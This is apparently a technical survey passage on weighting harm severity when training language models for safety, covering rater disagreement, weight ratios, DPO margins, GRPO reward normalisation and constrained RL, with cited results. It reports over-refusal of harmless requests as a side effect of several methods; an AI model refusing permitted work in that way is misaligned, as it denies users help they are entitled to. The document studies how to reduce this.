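Human ratings of severity vary partly because people value things differently. *Understanding international perceptions of the severity of harmful content online* (Jiang, Scheuerman and colleagues, 2021) surveyed 1,696 Facebook users in eight countries about 66 types of harmful content and found that the types people considered most severe varied significantly between countries. Scheuerman and colleagues published a taxonomy the same year that, according to *Harmful YouTube Video Detection* (2024), bases harm on what users perceive instead of on observable features of the content. If perception defines harm, more careful raters will not necessarily agree, and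 an average across countries may not match any country's views.

A rubric can make raters agree by settling such questions in advance, but the weights then depend on who wrote it. Ji and colleagues' rubric, written at Peking University, rates inciting and organizing regional independence as severe, alongside terrorist attacks on national leaders. It rates organized but unauthorized medium-scale protests as moderate. Developers elsewhere might well give the independence activity and the protests lower ratings.

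Ji and colleagues had GPT-4 suggest labels, which human annotators then reviewed. GPT-4 agreed with crowdworkers 82.3% of the time and with the researchers 86.2% of the time. The human groups agreed with each other at similar rates, from 83.8% to 88.2%. GPT-4's agreement rates are probably inflated, because the annotators could see its suggestions before they decided.

A model that reliably separates safe from unsafe content may still grade severity poorly. Ji and colleagues report their moderation model's F1 scores, which combine the share of its positive labels that are correct with the share of true cases it finds (1 is perfect). The model scored 0.93 for safe versus unsafe, but 0.49 for minor harm, 0.81 for moderate and 0.67 for severe. It labelled only 64% of the severe pairs as severe. It probably labelled most of the rest as moderate, since it missed just 6% of unsafe pairs overall.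 If severe samples are meant to get three times the weight of moderate ones, labelling 36% of them as moderate reduces their average weight from 3 to about 2.3.

Hu and colleagues found that general-purpose models have more trouble labeling harm in responses than in prompts. They gave GPT-5 a severity rubric based on Microsoft's public definitions and compared its labels with human labels. For distinguishing harmful from safe text, its F1 score was 0.87 on prompts and 0.31 on responses. Only 23% of the responses it labeled harmful were harmful according to the human labels, and it found only 48% of the harmful responses. DeepSeek V3.1 showed a similar gap between prompts and responses.

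Harmful responses were rare in this sample, which left more room for false alarms and explains part of the gap. Of 329 errors on responses, 233 were false alarms, 76 were missed harms, and only 20 were disagreements about how severe a harmful response was. Many of the errors involved educational explanations or alarming words in a harmless context. Adding examples from the dataset to the grader's instructions did not solve the problem. In training, such errors would penalize harmless explanations and could increase over-refusal.

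The errors also limit what a judge's scores can show about models. Hu and colleagues repeated their analysis on 600 public prompts and six models. GPT-5 rated responses as more severe than prompts in 3.5% to 9.7% of cases, depending on the model. The true rates may be lower, given how often GPT-5 raised false alarms on the human-labelled responses.

Yin and colleagues reduced the need for human labelling by generating responses at a chosen severity. People first selected between 273 and 502 suitable responses for each of the four harmful levels. The researchers then fine-tuned a separate model on each level's examples and labelled each new response with the level of the model that wrote it. This produced 2,600 severity-labelled training examples with no further human labelling. The classifier detected harmful content 4.3% better than WildGuard, the best public model in their comparison, and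 they report that training on severity levels contributed to its performance. The drawback is that a response milder or more severe than intended gets the wrong label.

### From ranks to weights

Levels 1, 2 and 3 rank harms by severity but don't specify how much worse each level is than the one below. The weights 1, 2 and 3 fit this ranking and make a severe harm three times as bad as a minor one. The weights 1, 8 and 24, which come from a medical scheme, also fit it but make a severe harm 24 times as bad. More accurate labels cannot show which set is right, because perfect labels would fit both.

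The choice of severity scores can greatly change how a developer should divide effort. In the worked example from the previous section, the developer had four units of effort to divide between a mild and a severe harm, with no transfer between them. If the severe harm is three times as bad, the best split leaves failure rates of 4.7% for the mild harm and 1.6% for the severe one. If it is 24 times as bad, the rates are 13.3% and 0.55%. Above a ratio of about 55, all the effort goes to the severe harm, and the mild failure rate stays at its original 20%.

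Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen (2025), in *A Comparative Analysis of Ethical and Safety Gaps in LLMs*, argue that the exact values matter less than their order. They propose the Relative Danger Coefficient, a score from 0 to 100 for comparing models. It sorts responses into good, uncertain, partially unsafe and directly unsafe, with example weights of 0, 1.2, 2.7 and 5.0. Leaving aside some added penalties, the score is

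$$100 \cdot \frac{1.2\,U + 2.7\,P + 5.0\,D}{5.0\,N},$$

where $U$, $P$ and $D$ are the numbers of uncertain, partially unsafe and directly unsafe responses, and $N$ is now the total number of responses. They base the weights on pilot testing, which suggested that partial instructions pose roughly twice the risk of vague hints and that full instructions are more dangerous still. They claim that any weights in the same order would give a meaningful comparison between models.

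The choice of weights can change which model looks safer. In an invented example, two models each give 100 responses. The first gives 20 partially unsafe answers, the second gives 10 directly unsafe ones, and the rest are good. With the weights above, they score 10.8 and 10.0, so the second model looks safer. Lowering the weight for partially unsafe answers from 2.7 to 2 keeps the weights in the same order but changes the scores to 8.0 and 10.0, so the first model looks safer. The weights cannot affect the ranking if, for every level of danger, one model has at least as many responses at or above that level as the other. A comparison of severity-weighted and uniform training is unlikely to meet that condition, since severity weighting tends to reduce severe failures but increase the number of mild ones.

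The four response types also measure how much detail an answer gives, which is closer to executability than to severity. Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen handle severity with a separate penalty, adding 5 points to the model's score if one or two outputs help with extremely harmful acts and 10 points if there are more. The weight of a severe answer relative to an ordinary unsafe one therefore depends on the number of prompts. With 170 prompts, the number in their automatic tests, a directly unsafe answer adds about 0.6 points and the first severe one adds about 5.6, or 9.5 times as much. With 1,700 prompts, the first severe one would add 86 times as much.

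Jiang and colleagues tried to measure the distances between severity levels directly. They suspected that a five- or seven-point scale would force people to compress large differences, so they asked for sums of money with no upper limit. Each participant stated how much they would fine the person who posted the content and how much Facebook should spend to remove it immediately. The researchers averaged the two amounts to get a severity score for each type of content. When the types were ranked from least to most severe, the scores rose exponentially in all eight countries. A scale with equal steps between levels would therefore understate the gaps at the top, at least as users perceive them.

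However, the survey does not provide ready-made training weights. To make answers comparable across people and currencies, Jiang and colleagues rescaled each person's answers so that the lowest became 0 and the highest became 550,000. This preserves the relative size of the differences but changes the ratios, which severity weighting depends on. For example, if someone's lowest fine was 100 dollars and their highest was 1,000, rescaling removes the tenfold ratio between them. The survey also covered social media posts, where the harm often comes from seeing the content, so its results may not apply to outputs such as weapon instructions, which may upset nobody who reads them.

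| Source | Scale | Top harmful level relative to the lowest | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ji and colleagues | Minor, moderate, severe | Not set | None |
| Yin and colleagues | Levels 1 to 4 within each topic | Not set | None |
| Li and colleagues | Question hazard from 1 to 5 | 5 times | The level number serves as the weight |
| Tereshchenko and Hämäläinen | Uncertain, partially unsafe, directly unsafe | 4.2 times | Pilot testing |
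| Jiang and colleagues | Sums of money | Exponential rise with rank | Survey of users |

The ratios of 4 or 5 look low for a scale that runs from discomfort to catastrophe. Under Ji and colleagues' definitions, a moderate harm can be one person's death and a severe harm can be large-scale casualties, so the number of deaths could differ by a factor of hundreds or thousands. Likelihood may offset much of this difference, since a single answer is probably much less likely to lead to mass casualties than to a smaller harm. A developer who sets weights from severity alone could therefore put far too little effort into preventing mild and moderate harms, and one who uses the level numbers as weights could put too little into preventing severe ones.

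No published ratio is well supported, so it makes sense to work out the training split for both a low and a high ratio before choosing. In the worked example, a developer unsure whether the true ratio is 3 or 24 would choose between mild failure rates of 4.7% and 13.3%. If 13.3% is unacceptable for other reasons, such as the number of users affected, that limits the severity weight regardless of the true ratio.

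## Putting severity into fine-tuning data and losses

Supervised fine-tuning and DPO learn from a fixed set of examples, so the developer has to build severity into the examples or the loss. The developer can use severity to set the sampling rate, the loss weight or the margin, which affect different samples and at different points in training. A developer can also use severity only to decide which response counts as preferred.

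### Drawing severe samples more often

The simplest option leaves the loss alone. Give sample $i$ a severity weight $w_i$ and draw it with probability

$$q_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}.$$

On average, this is equivalent to a loss weight of $w_i$, but individual updates differ. Training computes each update from a batch, which is a small group of samples. A sample with a weight of ten appears in ten times as many batches, but it counts no more than its neighbours in any one of them. In DPO, later draws also push less, since earlier ones have already widened that pair's gap. (DART, a method that comes up later with the direct comparisons, also uses weighted sampling.)

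In *GRANDGUARD*, Fan, Yang and colleagues (2026) applied the same idea when collecting data on risks to older chatbot users, such as scams, medication errors and falls. They asked 60 online participants to rate 13 types of risk from 1 to 7 by how much harm a chatbot could do if it handled them badly, ignoring how likely the situation was. The researchers then aimed to give each type a share of the unsafe prompts proportional to its average rating.

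Self-harm and suicide had the highest average rating, 6.64. A type with half that rating would get half as many prompts, and even a type that every participant rated at the minimum would get about 15% as many. The scale therefore limits how much the mix can favour severe harms, and Jiang and colleagues' survey suggests that the true gaps are wider.

Fan and colleagues used part of the dataset, mixed with general safety data, to fine-tune Llama-Guard-3, a classifier that labels text as safe or unsafe. Its F1 score on their prompts rose from 0.49 to 0.96. Their ablations (tests that remove one ingredient at a time) cover the general safety data, the mapping to the classifier's existing categories, and the harmless counterparts they wrote for unsafe prompts. None of them tests an equal mix of severity levels, so it is unclear whether the severity mix contributed to the improvement.

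In the last of those ablations, without the harmless counterparts, the classifier caught as many unsafe prompts as before, but almost half of the prompts it flagged were harmless. In a chatbot, the same mistake would be over-refusal, so extra severe samples probably need extra harmless ones that resemble them.

### Multiplying the loss

The second option draws samples uniformly and gives severe ones a larger coefficient. With $\ell_i$ as the loss on item $i$, the normalized form is

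$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,\ell_i}{\sum_i w_i}.$$

Because of the division by the sum of the weights, they change how training divides its effort without also increasing the total.

*Beyond Semantic Accuracy* (Chang, Pham and colleagues, 2026) applied this loss to air traffic control, where a model had to extract the action, callsign, altitude and other details from a controller's instruction. Forty controllers rated how serious it would be to miss or misread each kind of detail. On the resulting scale, callsign, runway and altitude count 1.0, heading 0.8, speed and radio frequency 0.4, and the name of the control unit 0.2. Training gave larger weights to tokens that carry critical details.

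They trained the same model, Qwen3-8B, once with ordinary cross-entropy and once with the weighted version, then tested both on 500 held-out instructions.

| Measure | Equal weights | Severity weights |
|---|---|---|
| Instructions with every action and required detail correct | 39.6% | 58.4% |
| Consequence-weighted score | 0.515 | 0.686 |
| F1 with all kinds of detail counted equally | 0.700 | 0.772 |

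This is a direct comparison against equal weights, and the difference is large, but it covers only one model and tests fact extraction rather than the suppression of harmful outputs. The equally weighted score in the last row also rose, though it should have stayed flat or fallen if weighting only moved effort from minor details to critical ones. One possible explanation is that much of the ordinary cross-entropy loss comes from tokens that every answer shares, such as formatting, and the weights moved effort away from those. A refusal dataset also has plenty of shared wording, but weighting whole samples by severity would not move effort away from it.

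Chang and colleagues also trained models to judge how dangerous a pilot's error was in repeating back an instruction, with larger weights for more severe errors. Llama-3.1-8B's accuracy on the risk level rose from 24% to 94%, but it also underrated the danger more often, in 8.0% of cases instead of 3.1%. The untrained model probably underrated few cases because most of its errors were overestimates or unusable answers. Still, weighting severe cases did not by itself prevent underestimates, which are the more dangerous mistake. The main results include no equally weighted run for this task, so we can't tell from them whether the weights helped.

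Normalizing the weights separately for each batch weakens their effect. In a batch of one, the weight cancels out. Suppose one sample in ten is severe and has a weight of 10, and each batch contains eight samples. A severe sample then counts on average only about 5.3 times as much as a mild one, because its own weight increases the number that the batch is divided by. Dividing by the average weight of the whole dataset avoids this.

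Response length can also cancel the weights. Many training setups average the loss over tokens, so a long response counts for more than a short one. If the safe response to a severe prompt is a 20-token refusal with a weight of 10, it counts as much as an unweighted 200-token answer to a mild prompt. The developer can preserve the intended ratio by averaging the loss within each response before applying the severity weight.

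### Weights and margins in DPO

DPO offers two places for severity, and it is easy to confuse their effects. Recall that $m$ is the gap that training has opened between the safe and the harmful response, relative to the reference model. A loss with both a weight $w$ and a margin $\delta$ is

$$\mathcal{L} = -\,w\,\log\sigma(m-\delta).$$

Differentiating with respect to $m$ gives the strength with which the pair pushes the model to widen the gap:

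$$\text{push} = w\,\sigma(\delta-m) = \frac{w}{1+e^{\,m-\delta}}.$$

Ordinary DPO has $w=1$ and $\delta=0$. The table compares it with a weight of 3 and with a margin of 2.

| Current gap $m$ | Ordinary DPO | Weight of 3 | Margin of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| −3 | 0.953 | 2.858 | 0.993 |
| 0 | 0.500 | 1.500 | 0.881 |
| 2 | 0.119 | 0.358 | 0.500 |
| 5 | 0.0067 | 0.020 | 0.047 |

The weight triples the push at every gap. The margin barely changes the push for a pair the model still gets badly wrong, because the push is already close to its maximum of 1. At a gap of 2, the margin multiplies the push by more than four, and at a gap of 5 by about seven. The margin therefore increases the push more than the weight does once the gap exceeds about 1.2.

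Once a pair is well separated, $\sigma(-m)$ is close to $e^{-m}$, and so

$$w\,\sigma(-m) \approx w\,e^{-m} = e^{-(m-\ln w)}.$$

A weight of $w$ acts like an extra margin of $\ln w$. A weight of 3 adds a margin of only about 1.1. Matching a margin of 2 takes a weight of about 7.4, and matching a margin of 5 takes a weight of about 148.

Weights and margins also differ in how they affect the gap that minimises the loss. Suppose that in 10% of otherwise similar pairs, the labels wrongly prefer the harmful response. Ordinary DPO then has its lowest loss at a gap of $\ln 9$, or about 2.2. A weight of 3 leaves that gap unchanged, because it multiplies the loss on correctly and incorrectly labelled pairs equally. A margin of 2 that always favours the safe response moves it to about 4.2. If every label prefers the safe response, no finite gap minimises the loss, and the gap keeps widening for as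 long as training runs.

This suggests that the choice should depend on how well the model already separates the severe pairs. If it has not yet learned them, a weight speeds up learning more than a margin does. If it separates them quickly and their gradients then shrink, a margin keeps them contributing to training for longer. Every pair starts at $m=0$, so in a short run a weight of 3 has the stronger effect at first, although a margin of 2 eventually overtakes it.

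### Margins that grow with severity

SafeDPO uses a single margin $C$, which makes it the uniform baseline for a severity margin. SafeDPO introduced this margin as a heuristic, but Nguyen and colleagues show that it follows from the penalized reinforcement learning objective. The penalty shifts the gap between the optimal model's probabilities for two responses by a fixed amount, and fitting the preference labels with a logistic loss then gives SafeDPO exactly.

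Their derivation labels each response 0 or 1, but the algebra does not depend on that. If $s(y)$ is a severity score instead, the same steps give

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma\big(m - C\,[\,s(y^h)-s(y^s)\,]\big).$$

In theory, a severity margin in DPO has the same effect as a severity-dependent penalty in reinforcement learning, but doesn't require generating new responses during training. A loss weight is not equivalent to such a penalty, because it does not change the gap that minimizes the loss for a given kind of pair.

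The same theory suggests how large the margin should be. In the worked example without transfer, the best split made severe outputs ten times rarer than mild ones, in proportion to their severity. A penalty of $C$ multiplies the odds of a response by $e^{-C/\beta}$, so a tenfold difference requires an extra margin of $\beta\ln 10$, or 0.23 when $\beta$ is 0.1. A harm a hundred times as bad needs only twice that, 0.46. The margin should therefore grow with the logarithm of severity, and a margin proportional to severity will be too large for the most severe harms.

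These numbers are too small to use directly. By the same formula, a margin of 2 would make a response about 500 million times rarer, which no real training run will do for a whole category of harm. The dataset contains only one or two harmful answers per prompt, and training against them does not suppress the countless others the model could write to the same degree. The developer therefore has to try several margins and measure the failure rate at each severity level.

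Margins that vary from pair to pair already have other uses. In *Robust Preference Optimization via Dynamic Target Margins*, Sun, Wu and colleagues (2025) write the general form as $-\log\sigma(r_w-r_l-\gamma)$, where $r_w$ and $r_l$ are the model's implied rewards for the preferred and rejected responses and $\gamma$ is the margin. They trace it to two 2024 methods, SimPO and DPO with an offset (Amini and colleagues). Their version gives each pair its own margin, which is larger when the two rewards are far apart.

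In one example about work stress, two sensible suggestions with rewards of 0.9 and 0.8 get a small margin, because the preference between them could easily be noise. A sensible suggestion paired with advice to get drunk, with rewards of 0.8 and 0.1, gets a larger margin. A penalty keeps the margins from becoming too unequal. Across several tests of helpfulness, the method beat other approaches by 4.4% on average, and it takes only a few extra lines of code.

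Sun and colleagues base the margin on confidence, whereas a severity margin depends on how bad the harmful response is. The two can conflict. For example, a judge might wrongly give a high severity score to an alarming but harmless chemistry explanation, and a large margin would then train the model hard against a good answer. Reducing the margin seems sensible when annotators disagree about whether a response is harmful at all. Margins can also depend on how often the model still fails, which raises separate problems.

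A larger gap does not guarantee a safer answer, either. DPO compares two responses, so training can widen the gap between their likelihoods by making both less likely, as long as the harmful one falls faster. Cherednichenko and Klypa (2026), in *Suan*, tracked this on Gemma-2 and found that the preferred responses became markedly less likely under both DPO and SafeDPO. A severity margin sets an even larger target for the gap on the prompts where it matters most what the model writes instead.

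Cherednichenko and Klypa also measured the side effects across eight model families. DPO and SafeDPO had some of the lowest attack success rates, but they refused more harmless requests and gave lower-quality answers. Their method, Suan, adds a margin with the opposite sign, so pairs that the model already gets right have less effect on training. It also keeps the likelihood of both responses close to their likelihood under the reference model. They report that Suan was almost as safe as DPO, without the loss of quality or the extra refusals. The comparison favours Suan somewhat, since they tuned its settings themselves and used published defaults for the others.

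Suan treats all harms alike, but a developer could adapt its reversed margin to account for severity by pushing less on mild pairs instead of more on severe ones. In the DPO loss above, at a gap of 2, a margin of −1 for mild pairs lowers the push from 0.119 to 0.047, while a margin of +1 for severe pairs raises it to 0.269. The risk of over-refusal would probably grow less than if every margin were positive.

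The damage an excessive margin can do depends on the shape of the loss. With the logistic loss, the push never exceeds 1, so a huge margin mainly prevents training from ever easing off. Nguyen and colleagues study a family of losses that includes the logistic loss and another called KLIEP, whose push is $1+e^{\delta-m}$. At a gap of zero, a margin of 2 raises the KLIEP push from 2 to 8.4, and a margin of 5 raises it to about 149. They warn that large values of $C$ make training numerically unstable, so they use a moderate $C$ and handle the rest by reordering and dropping pairs.

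### Severity as a ranking rule

Some methods use graded penalties to build the dataset and then train with an ordinary loss. Zhang, Elgohary and colleagues (2024), in *Controllable Safety Alignment*, designed one of these, CoSAlign, to make a model follow a written safety policy that can differ between customers. A games studio, for instance, might allow fights and blood but not severed limbs. For each prompt and policy, they generate several responses and have a judge model list the risks in each. Every response then gets an error score,

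$$e(y) = e_1 A(y) + e_2 N(y) + e_3 D(y), \qquad e_1 < e_2 < e_3,$$

where $A$ is the number of risk categories present that the policy allows, $N$ is 1 if the response fails to address the request, and $D$ is the number of categories present that the policy forbids. The preferred response must contain nothing forbidden, and the rejected one must have a higher error score. Zhang and colleagues then run supervised fine-tuning on the preferred responses, followed by standard DPO on the pairs.

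The penalties affect only which response in a pair wins. If $e_1$ is 1 and $e_2$ is 3, an answer with two allowed risks beats a refusal, but one with four loses to it. Once $e_3$ is larger than any score a permitted response can reach, raising it further does not change any pair. The size of the difference in error between two responses does not affect the loss either. CoSAlign's large penalty is therefore much closer to a rule than to a severity weight, and it depends on whether the policy allows the content, regardless of how much harm the content could do.

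The method taught the policy well. On a version of Llama-3.1-8B that already had safety training, supervised fine-tuning alone left 17.2% of responses both helpful and in breach of the policy. Adding the DPO stage cut this to 5.2% and slightly increased the share of helpful responses that followed the policy. The main experiments compare training stages and base models but do not vary the penalties, so they cannot show whether three penalty sizes work better than one.

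SafeDPO and CoSAlign exclude pairs in which both responses are harmful. A ranking rule that kept these pairs and preferred the milder response in each would use more of the severity information. But DPO may then make the milder harmful response more likely in absolute terms. Adding a pair for the same prompt that prefers a safe response to the milder one should reduce that risk.

### When a few samples dominate a batch

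Large weights make each update depend on very few samples. Suppose a batch of 32 contains one severe sample with a weight of 24, the ratio in the medical scheme mentioned earlier. If the samples are otherwise alike, the severe one supplies 44% of the update. The usual formula for effective sample size, $(\sum w)^2/\sum w^2$, gives about 5, so the batch is roughly as noisy as five equally weighted samples. With a weight of 3, the effective size is still 29.

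DPO updates can become concentrated on a few pairs even without severity weights, because each pair's push on the model fades as the model separates its two responses. One pair at a gap of zero pushes as hard as 75 pairs at a gap of 5. In a batch of 32 with one pair at zero and the rest at 5, that one pair supplies 71% of the total push, and a severity weight of 3 would raise its share to 88%. This concentration is useful if the pair shows a severe harm that the model has yet to learn to avoid, but harmful if the pair is unseparated because its label is wrong.

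Liu, Yang and colleagues (2026) observed this concentration in practice in *CompassDPO*. They trained Pythia-2.8B with ordinary DPO for three epochs and measured how much of each batch's gradient came from the most influential 30% of samples. The share was fairly modest at first and rose during training. Meanwhile, the model stopped improving at telling preferred from rejected responses on held-out pairs, and it got worse on some measures.

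Their remedy has two parts. The first, soft capping, lowers losses above the batch's 70th percentile part of the way to that level, so the hardest pairs still count, but less. The second starts after the first 30% of training. For pairs where the model's preference strongly contradicts the label, it mixes in some of the loss for the opposite preference, in case the label is wrong.

Attack success on the PKU-SafeRLHF test set was much lower than with ordinary DPO. Liu and colleagues also tested Dr.DPO, an earlier method for handling unreliable labels.

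| Model | DPO | Dr.DPO | CompassDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-2.8B | 57.1% | 17.0% | 13.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 26.6% | 4.4% | 4.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 20.6% | 2.0% | 1.6% |

More than one method can therefore achieve most of the improvement, which suggests that the problem is real and that the exact fix matters less. In tests on Pythia, capping alone helped more than the correction for suspicious labels alone. When Liu and colleagues deliberately reversed 30% of the training labels for that model, attack success was 69.1% with DPO and 22.1% with CompassDPO. None of these experiments used severity weights, so the claim that capping would also help with severity-weighted training is an inference.

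Combining the two methods is risky because a severe pair that the model has learned badly looks just like a mislabeled pair, with a high loss and a negative gap $m$. If CompassDPO mixes in a share $v$ of the opposite loss, the push on the pair becomes $\sigma(-m)-v$. For a severe pair with a gap of −3, $v = 0.5$ reduces the push from 0.95 to 0.45, and $v = 1$ trains the model slightly towards the harmful response. Exempting severe pairs with human-checked labels from the mixing would prevent this.

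The order of weighting and capping also matters. If the developer multiplies the losses by severity first, severe samples account for most of the highest losses in the batch, and the cap removes much of what the weights added. A cap that halves a sample's gradient reduces a weight of 3 to an effective 1.5. Capping first preserves the ratio between the weights, but a severe sample can still dominate. Liu and colleagues found that capping too strongly, or from too low a threshold, made results worse because it suppressed difficult pairs that were useful for training.

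Normalizing keeps the weighted loss on the same scale, but the severe sample in the batch of 32 still supplies 44% of the update. Gradient clipping, a standard safeguard that shrinks any update above a set size, also leaves that share unchanged. It shrinks updates with severe samples more often than other updates, which undoes part of the weighting.

Weighted sampling keeps any single example from contributing too much to an update, and a developer can go further by putting a fixed number of severe samples in every batch. This works best with many different severe samples. With only a few, the model trains on the same examples repeatedly and may memorize those answers without learning to avoid the harm in general.

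The remaining option is to limit the weights themselves, which may sacrifice less harm reduction than it seems. In the worked example, the severe harm is 24 times as bad as the mild one. If the weights determine how effort is divided, using the full weight cuts severity-weighted harm by 61% compared with an equal split. Capping the weight at 5 still cuts it by 48%, and the mild failure rate is 6.1% instead of the 13.3% under the full weight. In the batch of 32, the cap reduces the severe sample's share of the update from 44% to 14%.

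## Putting severity into reinforcement learning rewards and constraints

In reinforcement learning, the model writes new responses throughout training, so the developer can grade those responses. The grade can change the reward for each response, or it can be used in a constraint that limits how much harm the model does overall.

### Rewards that fall with severity

OpenAI trained GPT-5 with a graded reward, which it describes in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*. A reward model gives each response to a safety-related prompt a safety score $g$ and a helpfulness score $h$, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is their product:

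$$r = g \cdot h.$$

A response gets $g = 1$ if it fully follows OpenAI's content policy, $g = 0$ if it is a severe or definite violation, and a value in between if it is a borderline or minor violation. A response that declines the request can still get a high helpfulness score if it explains why and offers useful alternatives.

This score separates small violations from large ones, but it cannot rank the large ones. A definite breach of a rule about insults scores 0, and so do working weapon instructions. Zero is also the lowest possible reward, so replacing a fully helpful answer with the worst possible one loses only the reward for that helpful answer. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a detailed style of answering earns 1 in 99 cases out of 100 and gives dangerous instructions in the other, while a cautious style always earns 0.9. Training would favor the detailed style, which averages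 0.99. If dangerous instructions earned −100 instead of 0, the detailed style would average −0.01 and training would favor the cautious one.

OpenAI measured the severity of the remaining failures with a separate grader, a reasoning model without access to the content policy. The grader identifies the type of harm, assesses how likely and how bad it is, then assigns one of four severity levels.

| Level | Meaning |
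|---|---|
| Negligible | The worst harm is minor, or harm is extremely unlikely |
| Low | The worst harm is moderate and unlikely |
| Moderate | The worst harm is moderate and has a real chance of occurring |
| High | The worst harm is severe, or moderate or severe harm is likely |

OpenAI compared two pairs of models. The production pair was o3, which it had trained to refuse, and GPT-5 Thinking. On 620 prompts related to biological risk, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers were of moderate or high severity (11.0% moderate and 3.7% high), compared with 42.7% of o3's. GPT-5 Thinking also gave fewer unsafe answers, so the overall rate of serious failures fell from o3's by more than these shares suggest. However, the two models differ in architecture, training data and general ability.

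The two models in the controlled comparison had the same architecture, amount of safety training and other training data. In a test on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, the safe-completion model's unsafe answers were again less severe. On malicious requests for help with illegal activity, it failed slightly more often than the other model, though OpenAI thinks the extra failures were mostly minor. Severity weighting would produce the same pattern of slightly more frequent but less severe failures.

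Human reviewers, who did not see the policy either, rated answers to 2,000 prompts about illegal activity. In the controlled pair, safe-completion training reduced the share of answers rated unsafe or borderline unsafe from 13% to 10%. In the production pair, that share fell from 15% to 10%. The share rated clearly unsafe fell proportionally more, by a third in the controlled pair and by half in the production pair.

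Even the controlled comparison does not isolate the effect of the graded score, because the whole training method changed. Before reinforcement learning, OpenAI fine-tuned the safe-completion model on three kinds of response: direct answers, general answers without operational detail, and refusals that suggest alternatives. A model that has learned to leave out detail will probably fail less severely under any reward. To measure the effect of grading alone, a developer could round $g$ to 0 or 1 and keep everything else the same.

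Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, use a simpler graded reward. Their method, TARS, trains a small model to reason about a request before answering it. On harmful prompts, a moderation service scores the answer from 0 to 1 in each of several categories, such as hate and violence. If $v$ is the highest of these scores, the reward is

$$r = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v < 0.1, \\ 1 - v & \text{otherwise.} \end{cases}$$

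An answer with $v = 0.3$ earns a reward of 0.7, and one with $v = 0.95$ earns 0.05. The threshold at 0.1 gives the model some freedom to explore. Harmless prompts have their own reward for helpfulness. In early runs with only harmful prompts, the reward quickly reached its maximum, the responses became very short, and the model began to refuse harmless requests.

Kim and colleagues treat the moderation score as a measure of how harmful an answer is. The score may not measure severity well, since Yin and colleagues found that the confidence of safety classifiers was only weakly related to severity. Kim and colleagues also use the highest score across categories, so a 0.9 for harassment receives the same penalty as a 0.9 for violence.

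### How GRPO can erase severity

TARS uses Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), a common reinforcement learning method that can remove the differences in severity that a graded reward contains. GRPO samples a group of responses to the same prompt and gives response $i$, with reward $r_i$, the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \mu}{\sigma},$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the group's rewards. Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely.

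Suppose a safe response gets a reward of 1, a mild failure 0.7 and a severe failure 0. The table gives the advantages in four possible groups of eight responses.

| Group | Safe | Mild failure | Severe failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Four safe, four mild | +1 | −1 | |
| Four safe, four severe | +1 | | −1 |
| Four safe, two mild, two severe | +0.80 | +0.06 | −1.65 |
| Four mild, four severe | | +1 | −1 |

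In the first two groups, dividing by $\sigma$ removes the difference in severity, so training pushes equally hard against a mild failure and a severe one. A larger penalty does not help, because if severe failures earned −9 instead of 0, the standard deviation would grow by the same factor as the gap in rewards, and the advantages would still be ±1.

A larger penalty $C$ makes a harmful response rarer in the exact solution given earlier, but with GRPO the size of $C$ has no effect on a prompt whose failures all earn the same reward.

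Severity still affects training when a group contains both mild and severe failures, but the result may be unwelcome. In the third group, the mild failures have a slightly positive advantage, so training makes them a little more likely. In the fourth, where every response is harmful, training promotes the mild ones.

A developer can keep the differences between prompts by subtracting the mean without dividing by the standard deviation. The advantages are then ±0.15 in the first group and ±0.5 in the second. Alternatively, the developer can normalize first and then multiply the advantages by a severity weight for the prompt. Neither change stops training from reinforcing mild failures in a group with no safe response.

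The division can also magnify noise. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) trained Llama-3.1-8B with GRPO, using as the reward either a judge's estimated probability that the response was safe or the same probability rounded to 0 or 1. With the rounded reward, 92% of groups for harmful prompts had eight identical rewards and so gave no training signal, compared with 70–75% with the unrounded probability.

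Continuous rewards have the advantage of giving more groups a signal, but early in training the typical standard deviation in a group with a signal was 0.06 for the probability, compared with 0.41 for the rounded reward. Dividing by 0.06 magnifies differences about 17 times, so a difference of a few hundredths in the judge's estimate can affect training as much as the difference between a safe answer and a harmful one.

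Recent work on GRPO for safety has concentrated on the missing signal. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, point out that with rewards of 0 or 1, GRPO cannot distinguish a group that is entirely safe from one that is entirely harmful, since every advantage is zero in both. If each response is safe with probability $p$, a group of $G$ responses contains both kinds with probability

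$$1 - p^G - (1-p)^G.$$

A group of eight responses has about a 34% chance of including at least one safe response when the model answers safely one time in 20, and about an 8% chance when it does so one time in 100. The prompts on which the model fails most therefore give the least signal. In a preliminary experiment, Chen and colleagues found that about half of the groups contained only harmful responses.

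Their remedy adds a supervised loss on a prepared safe answer to each harmful prompt, so the model has a target even when all of its own responses are harmful. On Qwen3-8B, this raised the share of safe responses during training from 24% to 50%, but over-refusal also rose from 10.2% to 14.4%. Adding separate rewards for harmless prompts and a penalty for drifting from the original model on those prompts reduced over-refusal to 1.2%. Three other methods for recovering lost signals did no better than ordinary GRPO on average safety error, which combines harmful responses and over-refusal.

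Prepared answers address the fourth group in the table because they give the model something better to imitate than a mild failure. But Chen and colleagues still normalize rewards within each group, so their method does not restore the difference between the first two groups.

### Limits on average cost and on the tail

A developer can also keep harm out of the reward and limit it separately. Safe RLHF, which Dai and colleagues introduced in 2023, builds on reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It trains one model to score helpfulness and another to score cost, a measure of harm, and then solves

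$$\max_\pi\; \mathbb{E}[r(x,y)] - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}) \quad \text{subject to} \quad \mathbb{E}[c(x,y)] \le \tau,$$

where $c$ is the cost of a response and $\tau$ is the highest average cost that the developer will accept. During training, a multiplier on the cost rises while the model exceeds the limit and falls once it is below.

A limit on average cost can miss rare, severe failures. A model with a 10% chance of an output with cost 1 and a model with a 1% chance of an output with cost 10 both have an average cost of 0.1, so they count as equally safe under the limit. Safe responses can also have negative costs, so a model can offset a few very harmful answers by making its safe answers even safer.

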